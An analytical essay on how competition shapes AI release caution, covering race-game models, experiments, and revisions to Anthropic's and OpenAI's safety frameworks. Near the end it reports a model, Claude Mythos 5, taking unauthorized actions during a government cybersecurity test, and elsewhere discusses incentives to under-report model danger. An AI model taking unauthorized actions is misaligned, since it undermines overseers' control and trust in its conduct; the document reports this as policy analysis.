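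Approval speed also doesn't follow Hofstede's scores. Japan has one of the world's highest scores for discomfort with ambiguity, yet its agency had the shortest median approval time of the six agencies in a comparison reported by RAPS, at 290 days. The median was 356 days for the FDA and 430 for the EMA. But a fast review doesn't guarantee early access. In Kim and colleagues' study of cancer drugs, companies applied to Japan a median of 350 days later than to the FDA for the drugs that Japan approved.

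The most recent study suggests that companies' choices matter more than regulators' refusals. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, followed 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 of these treatments, or 33%, had no EU authorization for the same use. The EMA had refused only nine of them. Ding and colleagues subtracted these refusals, withdrawn or suspended products and approvals that came later:

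271 − 9 − 11 − 17 − 2 − 30 = 202

The study concludes that companies probably never applied to the EMA for most of the remaining 202. Small companies were much less likely than large ones to have an EU authorization. This is consistent with a commercial explanation, since entering the European market is expensive and prices there are lower, but the study had no data on the companies' own reasons. Still, anyone who looked only at which drugs were on sale would greatly overestimate how strict the EU's regulator had been.

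### What this implies for AI

A country's general reputation for caution does not reliably predict how it will treat a new AI model. For example, the US government's 2026 framework covered closed models but not open ones, and China's authorities have been stricter about political content than about open weights. Yet China is not generally quick to approve new technology. RAPS reports that the FDA reviewed cancer drugs a median of 182 days faster than China's regulator between 2020 and 2025, although slow reviews may reflect staff shortages as much as caution.

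A better forecast would consider one risk at a time. A government might be strict about models that help people make biological weapons but relaxed about unusually persuasive ones. The forecaster would need to know who advises the government on that risk, who bears the burden of proof and whether there has been a recent scandal. The same applies to companies, whose safety frameworks already set different thresholds for different dangers.

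The comparison with medicines fails in an important respect, because AI developers largely judge their own products. A drug company has to persuade an agency that doesn't profit from sales of the drug, but the people who estimate an AI model's risk usually work for the company that will earn money from its release. The 98% agreement between the FDA and the EMA therefore gives little reason to expect two competing AI developers to agree, even with the same evidence.

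Drug agencies in different countries can examine the same trial, but AI developers seldom have the same evidence because they mostly run their own tests on their own models. If one company withholds a model and another releases a similar one, that may be because they asked different questions or tested for different lengths of time. Government testers in several countries could provide a fairer comparison by judging the same model from the same results.

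The harm from a medicine falls mainly on patients who agreed to take it, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm people who never used the model. Pesticides in drinking water are a closer parallel, because the people exposed to them have not chosen the risk and may get none of the benefit. This is one argument for a strict limit even when a cost-benefit calculation would support a looser one.

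Early drug approval depends on being able to reverse the decision. The FDA can approve a promising cancer drug on limited evidence, require further trials and withdraw approval if the drug doesn't work. An AI developer that sells access to a model on its own computers can similarly withdraw the model, but it can't do so after publishing the weights.

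## Models and laboratory games of caution under competition

An AI developer can lose customers when a rival releases first, whereas a drug agency loses nothing when a foreign agency approves a medicine first. The threat of losing customers can lead a careful developer to lower its standard. Even if it holds back, a less careful rival can release a dangerous model. Theorists have modeled both problems, and experiments with people test some of the behavior that the theorists assume.

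### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

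A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because its own success is worth e more than a rival's. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and it would now win with less safety, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

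s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. The table also gives results for teams that know their own capability or everyone's, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ at 1.

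| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility (e) makes every case safer, as does a higher μ, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

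Under competition, information about capabilities can be dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', but this is hard to arrange when AI developers publish benchmark scores.

All these teams have the same values, yet they can choose different levels of safety, and an outsider could easily mistake that for a difference in culture. In a two-team race with e at 1, a team that knows its capability is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team that knows its capability is 0.5 chooses 0.25.

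The model describes a single race with one prize. A company that comes second with an ordinary commercial AI model still has customers, so e is probably well below 1 for most releases.

### When a cautious leader gives way

The same model can show how much caution a leader can afford when everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team L. The second team can win only by setting its safety below s − L, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

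s − L ≤ s × (1 − e), so s ≤ L / e

If the leader's advantage L is 0.2 and the second team's hostility e is 0.5, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The leader can be completely safe only if L is at least 0.5. The calculation uses the second team's hostility because that team decides whether to overtake. Even a leader with no hostility of its own must therefore cut its precautions when a hostile rival is close.

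Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a similar result with a different model. Players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown limit. They all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. This is strong theoretical support for the idea that lax developers make careful ones less careful. It also means that companies with different values could behave identically.

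Other models suggest that a lax rival matters only if it has a real chance of winning. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) analyses two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits until it catches up if hostility is moderate or if it has little capability. It cuts corners if hostility is high and the gap is small. In that case, catching up can reduce the danger to both states, because the state that was behind no longer needs to gamble.

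A simplified example shows how hostility and ability together affect whether a state takes a risk. Suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a 40% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e. The expected loss is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.5e from acting, so the state acts if e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same chance of disaster, it would act only if e were above about 0.67.

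Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a developer may put too much into capability if it overestimates its rival, which increases the risk. A developer that learns it is far behind may instead give up, which lowers the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. If a state would wait when the chance of disaster is 20% but go ahead when it is 15%, lowering the chance from 20% to 15% raises the actual risk from zero to 15%.

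Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. But in Polborn's earlier model, adding a second competitor creates the danger, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The number of developers alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how much pressure they are under.

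Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

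In the same model, a company that commits to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, because they have less need to hurry. This works only if the rivals believe the commitment, and they may not, because a company can usually revise its own safety policy.

A cautious leader is therefore most likely to keep its standard when it has a large lead, when rivals gain little from cutting corners, and when those rivals could tolerate the leader's success. It is most likely to lower that standard when a hostile and capable rival is close behind.

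### Developers that copy one another

Companies may also copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated up to about 1,000 developers that tended to copy more successful neighbors. Some developers always took precautions, while those that never did moved faster but risked losing everything.

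Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a probability p of losing everything, and the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, so each expects half of it. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish sooner and may lose everything, so each half is worth 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much per round. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

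However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Consider a developer that is equally likely to meet either kind. Safety is the better choice for it only if:

1/2 + 0 > 1.5 × (1 − p) × (1 + 1/2), so p > 78%

Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all developers were safe, but unsafe development tends to spread. The simulations confirmed this both when each developer competed with all the others and when each competed with only four neighbors.

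In a model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. In short races, those well-connected developers tended to choose safety, and others copied them. The researchers then added developers that stayed safe however much others earned. In long races, placing just one of these (0.1% of the population) in the best-connected position usually made the whole population safe. This sometimes also suppressed faster development when the risk was low enough to justify it.

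The result gives some hope that a prominent developer could spread caution instead of losing its own. But the simulated developers differed in their connections, not in their ability or attitude to risk. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so that benefit depended on well-connected developers earning more. Frontier AI also has perhaps a dozen developers, too few for a result about large networks to apply directly.

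### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen even if nobody is racing and every developer wants what is best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Since only one person needs to act, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken.

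Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of n developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases is:

1 − 0.9^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of making a bad release, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten, even if none has lowered its standard. A single bad release is therefore weak evidence of a bad culture, because even among ten equally careful developers, one will have made the most optimistic estimate.

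Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not fully independent. If all ten relied on one test and had no other source of error, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared test misleads everyone, and that separate errors bring each developer's total chance of a mistake to 10%. The chance that at least one of the ten releases is then about 45%. Shared errors make a harmful release less likely, but when one happens, the other developers may all have made the same mistake and so see no reason to object.

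One outlier has the opposite effect. If nine developers have a 10% chance of error and the tenth has such a low standard that its chance is 50%, the total becomes:

1 − (0.9^9 × 0.5) = 81%

Halving the error rate of the nine careful developers would reduce this to 68%, while bringing only the tenth up to their standard would reduce it to 65%. Improving the least careful developer can therefore help more than further improving all the others.

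The curse is most serious for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. One developer's mistaken release can also lead careful developers to release similar models, if they judge a model only by the risk it adds to those already available.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and still stronger evidence when more people could act. They also suggest deciding by majority vote. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is 0.9%. But a vote helps only if the losers respect it, and the least careful developer has the most reason to ignore it.

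The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most others who could have leaked them presumably disapproved. They concede that history does not clearly favor their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its reply. The same arithmetic applies to a beneficial model. If each of five developers had a 50% chance of wrongly withholding it, the chance that all five would do so would be only 3%. Whether the curse justifies more caution therefore depends on how often disputed releases are harmful and how bad the worst cases are.

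### Whether people match other people's restraint

The race models assume that people respond to incentives, but many people also respond to whether others are behaving fairly. Economists study this with public-goods games, in which each player can keep some money or contribute it to a fund that benefits the whole group. Withholding a dangerous model is similar, because one company makes the sacrifice and everyone is safer.

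Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr published a well-known version of the public goods game in 2001, played by 44 students in Zurich. Players in groups of four each had 20 tokens. Each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor had a net loss of 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended with 32 tokens instead of 20.

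The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Even the conditional cooperators usually gave a little less than the others' average.

This small shortfall can gradually destroy cooperation, and one free rider makes it happen much faster. Suppose that each conditional cooperator gives 90% of what the other three gave on average in the previous round, starting at 20 tokens:

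| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditional cooperators | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Three conditional cooperators and one free rider | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The second row shows what each conditional cooperator gives. Their attitudes never change, but by round 4 an observer would see four people who give little or nothing.

Some of this matching may come from confusion rather than fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found in 2016 that many people also matched contributions when they knew that the other players were computers, which could not benefit. Companies have experts to work out the payoffs, so they might be less likely to match their rivals out of confusion.

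Kocher and colleagues compared conditional cooperation in three countries in 2008, with 36 students in each:

| Country | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 8% |
| Austria | 44% | 22% |
| Japan | 42% | 36% |

The gap of about 36 percentage points between the American and Austrian students is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size (the margin of error is about 21 points). But each sample came from one group of students, so the result could reflect the university as much as the country. A high share of conditional cooperators also doesn't guarantee restraint, because these American students would have been the most likely both to cooperate with a careful group and to stop cooperating when others did.

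Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published a larger comparison in 2008, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In one version of their game, players could pay one token to make another player lose three. Average contributions in that version ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they did. This was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar behavior.

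These differences don't follow an East-West divide. Students in Chengdu contributed 13.9 tokens, close to the 14.5 in Bonn and 14.7 in Seoul. The experiment suggests that national background can affect how people enforce a norm, but not that Chinese developers would be less likely than German ones to respect it.

### Hidden danger thresholds

People cooperate more easily when they know exactly how much restraint they need. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15.

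When players knew that their group had to contribute 150 chips to avoid a loss, most groups succeeded. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups could discuss a target and make pledges beforehand, but many then contributed less than they had pledged.

The incentives explain why. If a group has 149 chips and knows it needs 150, one more chip costs a player €1 and saves that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is in that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player's own benefit is:

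0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

That is less than the €1 cost, although the ten players together would gain €2. By the same calculation, an expensive chip is worth its price to its buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that groups often avoided disaster when it was narrow but almost never did when it was wide.

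AI developers are much closer to the second situation, because nobody knows at what level of capability a published model would lead to a catastrophe. Better tests could therefore improve each company's decisions and also give all the companies a common threshold that each had a selfish reason not to cross. More precise estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be might help much less.

### Laboratory races

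The closest experiment to an actual AI race is Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival that chose Safe.

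The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split the points if they were tied. But a winner could lose everything, and this risk rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even the 90% maximum left a strong temptation to cheat once. In a nine-round race, two companies that always chose Safe would each get 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. A company that chose Unsafe just once against a safe rival would win the whole prize and face only a 10% risk of losing everything:

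(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × 0.9 ≈ 99

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.

The rival's behavior was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a person who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next would have about a 65% chance if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The preregistered analysis gave a weaker estimate, about 57%, and that effect could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Because earlier rounds influenced both players, neither figure proves that one player's choice caused the other's.

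The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also can't show the effect of competition.

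The study provides little evidence about national culture. About 44% of the participants were South African and 11% were Polish, and each of the other nationalities had too few participants to compare separately.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models had no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race, and describing the game differently could change their choices. AI players are therefore a poor substitute for people in this kind of research.

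Role-play exercises are more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. A 2025 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, based on 43 sessions, describes races as a recurring source of instability. The evidence came from the people who ran the game. The game's rules already included an AI race, and no comparison group played without one.

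### From players to companies

A student who loses €15 is under much less pressure than an executive who could lose a company. Executives also answer to investors, and several people usually share a release decision. In a 2012 review, Charness and Sutter concluded that groups tend to make more self-interested decisions than individuals. Companies might therefore hold back less than the students did when cooperation is costly.

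Other differences from these games could help companies cooperate. The leading developers know who their rivals are, expect to deal with them for years and have reputations to protect, while most players in these games are strangers who never meet again. In the laboratory race, each player risked only their own winnings. A developer would have more reason to be careful if it expected to be harmed by a catastrophe itself, but less if others would bear the harm.

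The results about hidden thresholds are the most likely to apply to companies, because they depend on payoffs that any company could calculate. The share of conditional cooperators is much less likely to be the same in companies, because it depends on who is playing, and nobody has run these games with the people who approve AI releases.

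## What cautious developers did when rivals moved ahead

In race models, a careful developer lowers its safety standard when a capable, less careful rival is close behind. Safety policies offer a partial test of this prediction, because companies date each version and usually explain what they changed. If the prediction is right, a rival should first release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a careful company should then loosen its rules in response.

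Anthropic has the longest record. It published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It loosened some promises partly because of competition, but before any rival had forced it to. It also held back some training twice in the second half of 2026, after dropping its implied promise to pause.

### Anthropic's exceptions for careless rivals

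The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to match each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and to pause if it couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research organization GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included competition from an ordinary commercial rival. The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help with the defense.

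Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer, even a respectable one, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it couldn't keep risk acceptably low. It also separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Strong protection against governments stealing model weights, for example, became an industry-wide recommendation.

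Williams and Freund point out that this reversed Anthropic's default. The company had previously promised strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals were careless. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior creates a duty for Anthropic.

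| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
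| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The duties to delay therefore don't apply to an ordinary new model, even if it is the best on the market.

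A leader's duty to wait also ends when it loses its lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make its model safe. It must wait at first, but it may go ahead once the gap is no longer significant, with at least two months of safety work unfinished.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when race models predict the most danger. Anthropic can still choose to wait, and it clarified this in April 2026. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

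### Loosening a promise in advance

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the July 2026 policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

By Anthropic's own account, it gave up the implied promise because of what its rivals might do. This supports part of the erosion claim, since the prospect of careless competitors weakened a careful company's commitment. It doesn't support the simpler claim that a company cuts corners after seeing a rival do so.

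Erosion is harder to detect when a company loosens its rules because of what it predicts rivals will do. Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing changes in companies' rules with the dates of rival launches, but a company acting on a prediction can change its rules before a launch. Rivals also find this erosion harder to prevent, because a year of good behavior doesn't prove that they will be careful when the stakes are higher. And a company that wanted looser rules for purely commercial reasons could claim to be acting on such a prediction.

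Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was probably not a hurried response to any single launch.

### American and Chinese rivals

Anthropic names no competitors in the policy. It refers to AI developers in general and asks countries to harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, so its reasoning applies to both domestic and foreign rivals. Karnofsky said that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, but chose not to name them.

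In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

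If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a lead over an American competitor, but only 12% to 23% of a lead over a Chinese one. This suggests that American companies are the main constraint on a delay of weeks, while Chinese developers become more important if a delay lasts most of a year.

Competition can explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause, without any difference between American and Chinese attitudes to risk. Its closest competitors are also American, and it would face the same pressure if every frontier developer were American.

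### OpenAI's clause and other comparisons with rivals

OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

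The last two conditions may allow a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 50%. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that blocking only 60% would add little risk overall. It would still be more protective than its rival. Having to announce the change is probably a stronger restraint, because OpenAI would face public criticism for weakening its safeguards.

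OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. An unannounced adjustment would break the company's own conditions, although outsiders might not notice one.

In 2026, OpenAI's framework came under pressure from the company's own models rather than its rivals. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, concluded that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A company looking for an excuse to match careless rivals would have had little reason to accept the extra computing or conclude that its model needed stronger safeguards.

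Some developers define the threshold itself relative to rivals, as Meta did in 2025 and DeepSeek did in December 2026. When a rival moves ahead, the developer's standard loosens automatically, so the developer doesn't need to change the text or announce anything.

Competitive pressure could also explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. They may instead have run into the same technical problems or copied one another's policies.

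### Reasons other than competition

Anthropic keeps a public list of changes to its rules, so readers can separate those that loosened the rules from those that tightened them. The table gives the most relevant changes and the company's reasons for loosening the rules.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full reassessment after six months of improvements to a model, not three; no fixed safety buffer | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent testing left less time for better tests, and fixed methods became outdated |
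| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | None listed | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No implied promise to pause | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Rivals might not do the same, and some targets were too hard to meet alone |
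| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Company must disclose redactions | Some of the information is highly sensitive |

Of these changes, Anthropic blamed competition only for those in version 3.0. It described the others as practical improvements, and some probably were. But it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month it first applied that standard. Companies may therefore loosen a rule because they now have to follow it, regardless of what their rivals are doing.

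Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for version 3.0. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It is hard to apply a rule that requires a pause at a certain threshold when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

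Some security targets also looked out of reach. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, which found that the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible" and would likely need government help. But the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry-wide recommendation is roughly one level lower, and RAND's finding doesn't show that this level is impossible.

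Part of Karnofsky's argument was that there was no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years, when Anthropic's leaders thought such protection might be needed, without drastically slowing development. A company without rivals could wait until its security was good enough, so the target was infeasible for Anthropic mainly because it was trying to keep pace with competitors.

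The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to under-report danger. If the company declared a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop work for years, but if it found the model was just below the threshold, it could continue. Karnofsky said he felt enormous pressure to reach the convenient answer, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

This problem would exist even if every rival were careful, because pausing would still be expensive. The new policy reduces it by letting Anthropic describe a risk as high and still release the model, but that also means admitting the danger has less effect. The company also has a new temptation to portray its rivals as dangerous, because that makes its own contribution to the risk look smaller.

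OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that serious consequences don't always prevent honest reporting. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" even though that rating triggered its strictest requirements. But it had a way to meet those requirements and put the model on sale the same month, whereas Anthropic expected meeting some of its own requirements to take years.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

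Critics of version 3.0 object to the new text, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone who joined the company because it had promised to pause if necessary can't easily undo that decision.

Anthropic's critics are right about what the company led people to expect, even if the wording allowed the change. The policy included an exception for careless rivals from the start, and the company could always revise it. But Anthropic presented the commitment in its opening summary and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

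Williams and Freund judge the change by comparing three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about this is better than keeping a commitment it wouldn't follow.

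Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can make a company less safe, because staff may spend time satisfying the letter of an outdated rule when other work would reduce risk more. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence of danger was unclear, the pause would fail as a warning. He thought it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

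The best argument for keeping the promise is that it would have made a dangerous release more embarrassing. Williams and Freund acknowledge this drawback of dropping it. A company that breaks a clear commitment attracts public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention, while one that publishes a frank risk report and releases the model anyway will probably attract less of both. Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

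Some fear that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports. A careful company could then spread looser promises more effectively than a careless one, because competitors can cite its reputation. Anthropic had earlier led the industry toward stricter policies, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one.

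### What Anthropic did after dropping the promise

Version 3.0 mainly weakened Anthropic's future obligations. The company kept its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, and promised to maintain or improve them. The new version also added a duty to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, which could raise standards.

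Anthropic then slowed down in the summer of 2026, though no rule clearly required it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria.

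Anthropic disclosed only in September that it had also stopped some of its work. In August, OpenAI had appeared to be the only company to do so. Both companies put new frontier models on sale in September, so neither seems to have fallen behind because of a pause of a few weeks. This weakens the argument that any pause gives careless rivals the lead, though a year-long pause could have a very different result.

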